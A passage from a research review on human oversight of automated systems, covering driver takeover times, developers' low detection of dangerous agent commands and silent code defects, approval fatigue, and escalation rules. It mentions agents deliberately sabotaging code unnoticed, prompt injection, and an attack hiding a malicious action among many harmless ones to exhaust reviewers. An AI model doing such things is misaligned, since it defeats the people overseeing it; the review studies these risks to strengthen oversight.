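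Steering and attention to the road were better after the regular six-minute switch-offs, and Merat and colleagues conclude that people do better when they expect to take over. The comparison is not a clean test of expectation, however. In the irregular drive, the system handed over control precisely when the driver was looking elsewhere, so those drivers were distracted as well as surprised. (About half of them had worked out by the third switch-off that they could keep the automation running by facing the road.)

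The table puts the three experiments side by side.

| What has happened | Time from the request, the switch-off or the start of the clip | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes leave the other task | 0.5 seconds | Gold and colleagues |
| Hands reach the wheel | 1.5 seconds | Gold and colleagues |
| First deliberate braking or steering | 2.1 to 3.7 seconds | Gold and colleagues |
| Viewer knows how many cars are nearby | About 7 seconds | Lu and colleagues |
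| Viewer knows roughly where they are | About 12 seconds | Lu and colleagues |
| Viewer can judge their relative speeds | 20 seconds or more | Lu and colleagues |
| Steering settles | 35 to 40 seconds | Merat and colleagues |

This sequence combines results from different drivers and set-ups, so it isn't a precise timeline. But people brake or steer several seconds before they could know much about the traffic around them, so their first action is a poor sign of readiness.

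### What slows people down and what speeds them up

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Tasks such as braking for a bright red stop sign produced some of the fastest times. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

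Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or tablet | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic on the road* | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
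| Being able to anticipate the request* | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Getting a request, instead of having to spot the problem | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Having taken over once before | 1.00 second faster |
| Getting a sound or vibration, instead of only a visual signal* | 1.41 seconds faster |

*Five or fewer studies.

A single earlier takeover saves a full second, a large gain for very little training. Someone in an hour-long simulator session probably expects something to happen, while the owner of a reliable car may not have taken over for months. If practice and expectation help as much as these studies suggest, real first takeovers could be considerably slower than the laboratory average.

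How quickly drivers take over seems to depend more on what they are doing with their eyes and hands than on how hard they are thinking. In the statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to all the studies, drivers took longer to take over when they were doing visual tasks or using handheld devices, while mentally demanding tasks made no significant difference. Mental demand might do more harm to the quality of drivers' decisions, which the model didn't measure. Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent effect of age.

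People also take over more slowly in complicated situations. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers with nothing else to do needed 2.6 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic.

Liang and colleagues report an average takeover time of about 1.1 seconds on real roads, based on 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers. That is less than half the figure from Zhang's mostly simulated drives, but it doesn't show that simulators overstate takeover times, because the drivers on real roads may have been paying closer attention. The Google figure of 0.84 seconds cited in Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, comes from professional test drivers, whose job is to watch the car. Someone who supervises several agents is, almost by definition, doing something else when the request arrives.

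### The slow tail

Most takeover experiments put people under pressure, so their averages describe how fast people react to an emergency. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examines non-urgent takeovers, such as when a car approaches its motorway exit. Twenty-six people drove a simulator at 70 miles per hour, once while watching the automation and once while reading a magazine. Every 30 to 45 seconds, an icon and a recorded voice prompted them to take over or hand control back. The researchers told them to comply only when they felt it was safe.

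The median takeover time was 4.6 seconds for people who were watching and 6.1 seconds for people who were reading. Individual times varied much more, from 2 seconds to nearly 26, and the slowest was from someone who had nothing to read.

Some drivers presumably delayed by choice, since the researchers had invited them to wait for a convenient moment. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish between being able to take over and being motivated to do it at once. For a designer, though, the delay matters more than the reason for it. If the car leaves its automated zone after 10 seconds, a driver who takes longer than that is too late, whether they were confused or finishing a paragraph.

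A time budget set at the median takeover time would be too short for half of all takeovers. The average is only a little better, because a few very slow responses raise it, but not enough to cover those responses. University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) quotes Stanton on the need for "accommodating the full range of response times". His co-author's thesis adds that human-factors engineers normally design for 90 percent of the population, but that takeover research had moved away from this practice by reporting averages and often omitting the range.

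Even a time budget that covers 90 percent of responses may be too short for a fleet. If a supervisor gets 40 handoffs a day and the budget covers 95 percent of responses, two responses a day will still come too late. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average takeover time and its standard deviation, so difficult conditions that slow the average response tend to delay the slowest ones even more.

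Liang and colleagues suggest building the time budget from two parts:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left after the person's first action to complete the manoeuvre properly. In studies that recommended a particular budget, the buffer averaged 6.0 seconds, on top of an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, so people need roughly twice as long after the first action as before it. The recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the speed, the traffic, the drivers and what the researchers counted as success.

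One proposal is for cars to predict the takeover time for each driver and situation and adjust the warning to match. That seems sensible, but cars should predict how long a slow response would take, not the expected one. Otherwise, drivers who respond more slowly than expected would still get too little warning.

Liang and colleagues say that results first improve as drivers get more time to take over, then gradually decline, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The improvement has decent experimental support, but the decline is more of a hypothesis, and one study they cite found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

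### Remote operators

A remote operator helps a vehicle from a desk, using its cameras and sensors. The reviews by Zhang and Liang cover people who were already sitting in the car, so their averages do not measure how long a remote operator needs to take over. There are good reasons to expect remote operators to need longer.

A driver who looks up from a tablet already knows which road she is on, what the weather is like, and whether traffic was heavy ten minutes ago. She can also feel the car braking or leaning into a bend. A remote operator who opens a video feed has none of this. The operator may also have been helping a different vehicle with a different problem a few seconds earlier, and has to put that situation out of mind before making sense of the new one.

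Lu's experiment is probably the closest of the driving studies to this situation, although it was not designed to be. The viewers watched each clip on a monitor without having seen the traffic beforehand. They felt no movement and heard a standard motorway noise that gave no information about the other cars. They needed 7 to 12 seconds to work out the layout and at least 20 to judge the speeds. A remote operator also has to notice the request, open the feed and find out why the vehicle sent it. The scene is also likely to be more unusual than a straight motorway where every car keeps its lane and speed, since an ordinary scene would not have triggered a request. Twenty seconds therefore seems an optimistic estimate of the time needed to understand moving traffic remotely.

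The effect of switching between vehicles is less certain. Crandall and Cummings measured an extra 1.6 seconds when software chose the next vehicle, but they used a simple maze, and operators have more to forget and rebuild in a street scene. Operators may also carry over an assumption from the previous vehicle, such as which lane is closed, and give a wrong answer rather than a slow one. A company could test for both problems by giving the same scene to operators who have just finished with another vehicle and to operators who have been watching this one, then comparing their times and mistakes.

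If an operator needs 15 seconds to finish with one vehicle, 20 to understand the next and 5 to decide, a car that kept going at 50 km/h would cover more than 500 metres in that time, even without network delay. The operator therefore cannot be responsible for emergency braking. The vehicle has to reach a safe state by itself before the operator helps it continue.

### What carries over to software agents

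Most coding agents can pause safely. One that asks which date format to use may be able to wait hours for an answer, so it matters little whether the developer replies after 3 seconds or after 30. The figures in seconds from driving research therefore have almost no direct use here, and neither do the findings about hands and pedals.

When a developer takes over from a software agent, the slow part is understanding the state of the task. A driver can see most of what matters by looking at the road for half a minute, but the state of a software task depends on earlier events that the screen doesn't show. If an agent has worked for eight hours and its log contains 600 steps, reading each step for 3 seconds takes half an hour, and that only tells the developer what the agent did. She still has to find out what it assumed, which of its early choices the later ones depend on, and what other people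 have changed in the meantime.

The gap between acting and understanding probably also exists when people take over from agents, and it may well be wider than in driving. Clicking "approve" or typing "try again" takes a second, much like grabbing the wheel. In the example of the stuck data transfer, the developer could restart the job within a minute of opening the alert, before she realises that customers are still writing to the old server. Her response time would look excellent, but a better sign of a completed takeover is that she no longer has to correct her own first instructions, much as a driver's steering settles down.

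Time pressure probably does similar harm, and software designers can create it by accident. If an approval prompt disappears after 30 seconds and the agent carries on, the developer is in much the same position as Gold's drivers with the five-second warning, except that no obstacle made the deadline necessary. Long waits also cause problems, because a question left overnight reaches someone who has forgotten the details. Storing the details with the question is a better remedy than rushing the answer.

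Some agents cannot simply pause. The agent that called a paid service 4,000 times in ten minutes would make another 2,000 calls if the developer took five minutes to react. Pausing the data transfer would not stop the two copies from diverging. Here the time budget depends on the systems the agent has touched, whether or not the agent is running. The developer can lengthen it by setting up a safe fallback beforehand, such as a spending limit that blocks further calls, or a switch that makes both databases read-only until she works out what happened.

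## What people catch when AI agents ask for approval or hand in work

A driver who gets a takeover request knows that something needs attention, but a developer who gets a permission request or finished work from an AI agent usually doesn't. Most of the commands her agents want to run are harmless, and much of the code they hand in is fine. She has to pick out the dangerous commands and faulty code, and the share of them she recognises is her *detection rate*. Several studies from 2026 measured this rate for people working with AI agents, and it was often below half.

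### Permission requests

The largest of these studies comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work while the agent repeatedly asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused.

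Only about 17 percent of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two groups are different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and less reason to read carefully. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with an automatic checker, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026)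 accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps isn't safe, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the checker protects against malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

In real use, people reject 3 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. The 3 percent is hard to interpret by itself, since most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A plan describes the work as a whole, and the user knows better than anyone whether it is the work she wanted. The 39 percent shows that these users don't simply approve whatever appears on the screen, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan. It also isn't a detection rate, since rejecting a plan may just mean asking for changes.

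### Approval fatigue

To illustrate approval fatigue, suppose the developer's five agents send her 1,000 permission prompts a week, one of which is dangerous. At 5 seconds each, they take her about 83 minutes a week. At the testers' detection rate, she would catch one dangerous command every seven weeks or so, after about ten hours of reading. In the same period she would approve more than 7,000 harmless requests, each of which gives her another reason to think that reading them is a waste of time. Rare targets are also harder to notice, even for someone who is looking for them.

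Many users respond by turning off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and lists the user's review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

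Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people review agents' actions more carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of some other worrying practice, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

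Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful with permission requests. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review can miss harmful actions, since an agent that reads a password file and sends it somewhere may still hand in a flawless function. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests they still received, although usage records that Wu and colleagues cite suggest that experienced users interrupt their agents more often.

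The survey relies on people's descriptions of their own habits and can't show cause and effect. Still, a company that emails everyone a warning after an incident probably won't see much change.

### Finished work

A developer reviewing finished work has more to look at than one approving a single command, and usually more time. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how 36 programmers reviewed such work. Each programmer had six short Python tasks, for which an AI agent wrote the code. They could read and edit the code, run it on examples and question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the programmers were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

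The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it was wrong and the checks failed. In the last two it was wrong but the checks passed, which Dissanayake and colleagues call a silent defect. One of these tasks required a running total of each member's charges, and the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance that wasn't zero.

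The programmers resolved 28 of the 71 usable tasks with a silent defect, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows that they had been actively working.

| How far the programmer got | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Started the task | 71 |
| Did at least one check beyond the required ones | 65 |
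| Checked a risk specific to this task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect in that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more defects were fixed without a targeted test, bringing the total to 28. The largest drop was between the number of tasks where programmers checked something and the number where they checked something relevant. In 23 tasks, they only did things like rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five others, they had the wrong output in front of them but didn't realise what it meant.

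Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Fixing a defect takes time, and someone who has noticed something odd has a reason to keep going, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that people should take longer. How they spent that time may be more informative. They weren't typing for 62 percent of the time when they resolved a defect, compared with 43 percent when they missed one, which fits with stopping to read and think.

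A visible failure may make people more alert for a short while. Programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 (9.1 percent) when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, and two more catches would have tripled the rate. Across all tasks, programmers did about equally well before and after they had seen a visible failure (39 and 40 percent). It is plausible that one success is enough to make people less alert again, but these results are very weak evidence for it.

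Feedback may have helped more. After the first three tasks, the programmers saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28 to 51 percent. They didn't check more often in the second half, but they caught more of the defects their checks revealed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and one participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Developers at work rarely find out so quickly or clearly that they have missed something.

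The 39 percent average may not hold in other settings. The rate ranged from 8 percent for one defect to 75 percent for another, so other defects could have produced a very different average. The rate also rose with programming skill, from 17 percent among the six beginners to 57 percent among the seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Since two-thirds of the tasks contained a fault, the participants had more reason to be suspicious than a developer whose agents usually do the work correctly.

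People also do badly when there is much less to read. Some researchers have suggested that developers could review AI-written assertions instead of whole programs. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a short function, its description and one assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. The programmers were right about 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, which is no better than guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

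All of these faults were accidents or imitations of accidents. *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that most developers also miss deliberate sabotage by a coding agent.

### How reviewers decide that work is good enough

Reviewers can't check everything, so they look for signs that the work is sound. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they do this. The developers set limits for their agents and planned the work with them beforehand, but rarely watched them while they ran. Most of the checking came at the end, and it relied on four shortcuts:

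- **The plan stands in for the work.** Having agreed a sensible plan with the agent, developers assumed that it had followed the plan.
- **Passing tests stand in for correct code.** Test results are much quicker to read than the code itself.
- **A skim stands in for a review.** Developers glanced over the changes, the agent's reasoning or its summary for anything that looked wrong.
- **The agent's judgement stands in for their own.** This happened mostly when they were working with something unfamiliar.

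The last of these is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Someone who barely knows a language can judge only whether the code looks like it works, and AI agents are very good at producing code that looks that way. Some developers gave the same task to two different agents and felt safer when the answers agreed. This helps if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but both can easily misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

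Passing tests don't prove that code is correct, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that the automatic checks were incomplete, but after the checks and test cases had passed, one of them still "assumed the solution was correct".

A process that looks sensible can be just as misleading, because reasonable steps can still contain a bad number. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three small studies, with 12 people each, on an agent that uses a web browser to find information. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the 12 completed runs, it couldn't find the youth ticket price and made an estimate,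 and only three of the six people noticed. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the steps had seemed reasonable.

Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that developers take these shortcuts because they can't review everything in full and have to settle for something good enough, not because they are lazy. That seems right for some work. One developer let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another, working on part of a larger system, read and approved every line. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks in the summer of 2025. Agents now take on much longer tasks, which makes reading every line less realistic. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 percent of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents produce.

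The shortcuts are also hard to spot from outside. A manager reading the logs from *Looks Fine to Me* would see extra checks in 65 of the 71 tasks and might conclude that the reviewers were doing their job. But opening files, running tests and asking follow-up questions count as evaluation only if they could have exposed the fault, which the logs don't record.

Something similar may be happening in real projects over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22 percent between people's earliest and latest reviews. Over roughly the same months, approval of human-written changes in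 the same projects fell.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, which weakens their argument. The agents received updates during the period, and the data contain no direct measure of code quality. Telling the two explanations apart would require counting the faults that reviewers let through.

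### Are people poor checkers, or do they get the wrong things to check?

There is a strong case that people are simply poor at this kind of checking. In Anthropic's experiment, the prompt showed the dangerous command. Kaufman and Murali's programmers had everything they needed on one screen. An explanation of the assertion didn't help them overall, and poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did. After two rounds of studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a better display for their browsing agent. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

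Mitchell and colleagues instead blame design, arguing that developers of AI agents tell users to review and double-check but give them almost none of the means to do it. An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the user could not detect the problem even by reading the prompt carefully, because the agent copied the rows in an earlier step.

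Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of that action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
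| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests with the last prompt as with the first. Most of the improvement came from giving them the missing facts. Arranging those facts may have reduced approvals further, but that difference could be chance. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with or without the new arrangement.

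The two explanations are about different failures, and both are probably right. Even a careful reader will approve a dangerous action if the prompt leaves out the fact that makes it dangerous, and a better prompt can help with that. It won't help when the prompt already shows the danger but the reader has stopped reading. With the least informative prompt, Hossain's volunteers still refused 45 percent of unsafe requests, many of which had nothing visibly wrong with them, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands. The people and tasks were too different for a proper comparison, but one likely reason for the gap is that half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, while each tester saw a single bad one among dozens. For the same reason, the 24.2 percent in the last row would probably be much higher in everyday use.

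It would help to test Hossain's best prompt in Anthropic's set-up, with one dangerous request hidden among 50 harmless ones. If most people caught it, that would be good evidence that prompt design is the main problem. Until someone runs this test, it seems safer to assume that a person will miss most of the rare dangerous requests in a long stream of routine ones, however good the prompts are.

Human approval can still be useful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post about the automatic checker, says that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to the checker is "arguably a regression". The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Staying careful is difficult, but it is more realistic with three requests a day than with 200. Willison would rather rely less on human or automatic judgement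 and run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do serious harm. In the developer's case, an agent without access to the live database can't delete its tables, whatever she approves.

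## Deciding when an agent should call a person

An escalation policy has to fall between asking the supervisor about every command, which tires her, and never asking, which gives her no chance to catch mistakes. A short calculation gives a starting point.

### A threshold for calling

Suppose one of the developer's agents is about to run a command. Let *p* be the chance that the command is harmful, *L* the loss if it is harmful and nobody stops it, *d* her detection rate, and *c* the cost of asking, which includes her time and the agent's delay. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, she pays *c* for certain and still suffers the loss when she fails to recognise the danger, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Asking is cheaper when

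p × d × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (d × L)

Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful command causes a $10,000 loss and each request to the developer costs $5. If she catches 80 percent of dangerous commands, the agent should ask whenever the chance of harm is above 0.06 percent, or about 1 in 1,600. If she catches only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold rises to 0.37 percent, or about 1 in 270. For a command with a 0.1 percent chance of harm, a $5 request saves $8 on average at the higher catch rate but only $1.36 at the lower one. A person who checks badly should therefore get fewer requests, but many organisations do the opposite after an incident.

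The formula assumes that asking never makes things worse, but people also refuse harmless requests. Hossain's volunteers refused roughly one in ten of them. If each wrong refusal wastes $50 of work, these refusals add about $5 to the average cost of a request, which doubles the threshold.

Reviewers can also introduce mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads financial documents, and the rule accounts for the share of entries that are still wrong after human review. If that share is 3 percent and the software alone gets 2 percent wrong, review makes the results worse even when it costs nothing.

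For very large losses, the threshold is too small to use, because nobody can estimate such small probabilities for a single command. With a loss of $1 million and a detection rate of 13.6 percent, for example, the agent should ask about anything with more than a 1 in 27,000 chance of harm. Willison's advice to restrict what the agent can reach is more practical in these cases.

### When more calls catch less

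The detection rate also depends on how many requests arrive. Suppose the developer's agents take 500 actions per working day, or 10,000 a month, of which 10 are dangerous. Software ranks the actions by risk and sends her the riskiest. The numbers in this table are invented, except for the last detection rate, which is the testers' 13.6 percent.

| Requests per day | Share of dangerous actions sent to her | Her detection rate | Dangerous actions caught per month |
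|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 80% | 4.0 |
| 25 | 80% | 60% | 4.8 |
| 100 | 95% | 30% | 2.9 |
| 500 | 100% | 13.6% | 1.4 |

The most cautious policy catches the fewest dangerous actions. Every one of them reaches her, but she recognises only about one in seven.

The threshold formula misses this effect because it considers each request separately. At 25 requests a day, one more request lowers her detection rate by about 0.4 percentage points. The requests she already gets contain 0.4 dangerous actions a day, with an expected loss of $4,000 if she catches none of them, so the extra request adds about $16 in expected losses from dangerous actions she misses. Including this raises the cost of the extra request from $5 to $21 and the threshold from 0.08 to 0.35 percent.

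*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the same effect with 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews, called its capacity. Each additional review then lowered its reliability by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 42 percent of dangerous actions got through when the system escalated 64 percent of all actions, and 57 percent got through when it escalated everything. Capacities of 10 and 50 produced the same pattern.

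Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, so we can't use it to find the best rate for real people. The 64 percent rate isn't a sensible target either, since two-thirds of the actions in the set needed a person. But the assumption of fatigue is plausible, and it fits the lower detection rate of Anthropic's testers late in their sessions.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In the simulation, an attack using 50 harmless actions succeeded 40 percent of the time against a policy that escalated 88 percent of routine actions. Against a policy that escalated 26 percent, no attack succeeded until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

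### The research behind the rule

In the 1950s, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should refuse to guess. Under his *reject option*, the machine rejects a character if its best guess is too likely to be wrong, and the cut-off depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. If an error is ten times as bad as asking a person, the agent should act only when it is at least 90 percent sure. This is the developer's rule with a detection rate of 100 percent.

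Eric Horvitz of Microsoft developed the idea for everyday software in a 1999 paper on *mixed-initiative* interfaces, where either the person or the software can take the next step. One example was an email assistant that estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if this was unlikely, asked the user if it was fairly likely, and went ahead if it was very likely. Asking gives software a low-effort option between acting and doing nothing.

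These rules still depend mainly on the machine's confidence. *Learning to defer*, a line of machine-learning research that grew from about 2018, also considers how accurate the person is. A system trains on past cases that include both the correct answer and the person's answer. A wrong answer counts as an error whether it came from the system or from the person who was passed the case, so the system learns to pass on cases where the person is likely to do better. If an AI is 70 percent likely to be right about each of two cases, and the person is 95 percent likely to be right about the first and 60 percent about the second, only the first should go to the person.

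*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) points out that most of these methods learn the rule once from stored records. This is a drawback for AI agents because a new model can change which cases need a person.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) adds a limit on how many cases each expert can receive in a given period, such as a day. The length of the period matters because a team that can handle its monthly total may still get too many cases on Mondays.

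*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person's accuracy as changing with workload, first rising as they warm up and then falling as they tire. The same hard case may therefore go to the person in the morning and stay with the AI in the afternoon. The method was more accurate than earlier ones on four image datasets, but the experts were simulated.

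Several agents sharing one person create a further problem. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that lack a piece of information and can search for it, ask for it, or carry on with other parts of the task. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the answer is in the company's records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30 percent chance of success. The chance falls to 21, 14 and 8 percent after one, two and three failures, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer. At some point asking becomes better than searching again.

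An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, even when it could still find the answer itself, because it can work while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that treats each agent separately is always best, since the effect of a question depends on which others are waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three common rules. In their model the person always answers correctly, so it applies better to questions about date formats than to requests for permission.

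### What can trigger a call

Nobody knows the exact chance that a command is harmful, so an escalation policy relies on signs that harm is likely or that the loss would be large, rather than applying the threshold directly.

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own uncertainty | It doesn't know which date format is right | Mistakes it is confident about |
| Irreversibility | It is about to delete a database table | Harm that builds up from reversible steps |
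| Scope of permission | Told to tidy up one project, it changes another | Harmful actions within its permission |
| Lack of progress | It calls the same service 4,000 times | Steady progress in the wrong direction |
| Disagreement between models | Two checkers differ on whether a command is safe | Mistakes the models share |
| Random audit | One finished task in fifty gets a full review | Nearly everything outside the sample |

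Irreversibility is probably the best trigger to start with, because irreversible actions can cause large losses but would produce few requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions that agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. At that rate, the developer's 500 actions a day would produce four requests. But the estimate comes from a language model that judged each action separately, without information about how the actions combined. In the stuck data transfer, each copying step might have looked reversible by itself.

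The wording of a command is also a poor guide to whether the user can recover from it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) includes scenarios in which an agent permanently deletes either a disposable cache file or someone's thesis. A trigger that looks for the words "permanently delete" would treat them the same. To distinguish them, it needs to check what the file is and whether a backup exists.

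*DelegationBench* also tests scope of permission. In one pair of scenarios, an agent is about to move a meeting. The user has told it to move the meeting in one scenario, and only to look for conflicts in the other. Across 12 such pairs, all ten models' willingness to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the user hadn't asked for the action. But a majority of the three students who labelled the scenarios still approved acting in 8 of the 12 cases. A strict scope trigger would therefore cause some escalations that people consider unnecessary.

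Written rules remove much of this uncertainty. When Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit policy, they chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97 percent of the time. So the developer will probably do better to write "ask before changing anything outside this project" than to trust her agents to infer it. The test used short, artificial cases, and agents have more chances to overlook a rule during a long task.

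Lack of progress is a useful signal because other software can measure it without relying on the agent. A simple monitor can count repeated errors, money spent, or time since the last passing test. Disagreement between models is harder to use. In Turan's study, one language model playing a cautious reviewer marked 45 of the 125 actions as safe, while another playing a pragmatic reviewer marked 87, so they disagreed on at least 42 actions, about a third of the total. On hard cases like these, calling a person whenever the models disagree would produce far too many requests.

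Random audits catch few faults, but they can reveal what the other triggers miss. Mitchell and colleagues note that audits don't depend on the supervisor's judgement in the moment, so they keep working when that judgement declines. This is true of how an audit selects cases, but someone still has to review them, preferably a person who didn't handle the original requests.

Triggers that may look reasonable individually can together overwhelm the supervisor. Six triggers that each fire on 2 percent of 500 daily actions could produce 60 requests a day. It therefore makes sense to limit the total number of requests first, then rank requests from all the triggers together to decide which fit within the limit, with exceptions for the few actions that always need a person.

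### Whether agents ask at the right time

When facts or preferences are missing, the main trigger for calling a person is the agent's own uncertainty. The agent has to notice the gap, realise that it can't fill it, and ask about the right thing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier benchmarks mostly placed the gap in the opening instructions. HiL-Bench places it within the work, so an agent can find it only after starting.

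Researchers took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in most of them. One task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of racing data without defining "quick". An agent can ask a simulated person questions, but the person answers only those about the removed or obscured information.

Given all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 percent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for missing information, it solved 39 percent, the best result of the four models. It found 61 percent of the gaps, and about half of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex found 14 percent of the gaps. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than about one in ten.

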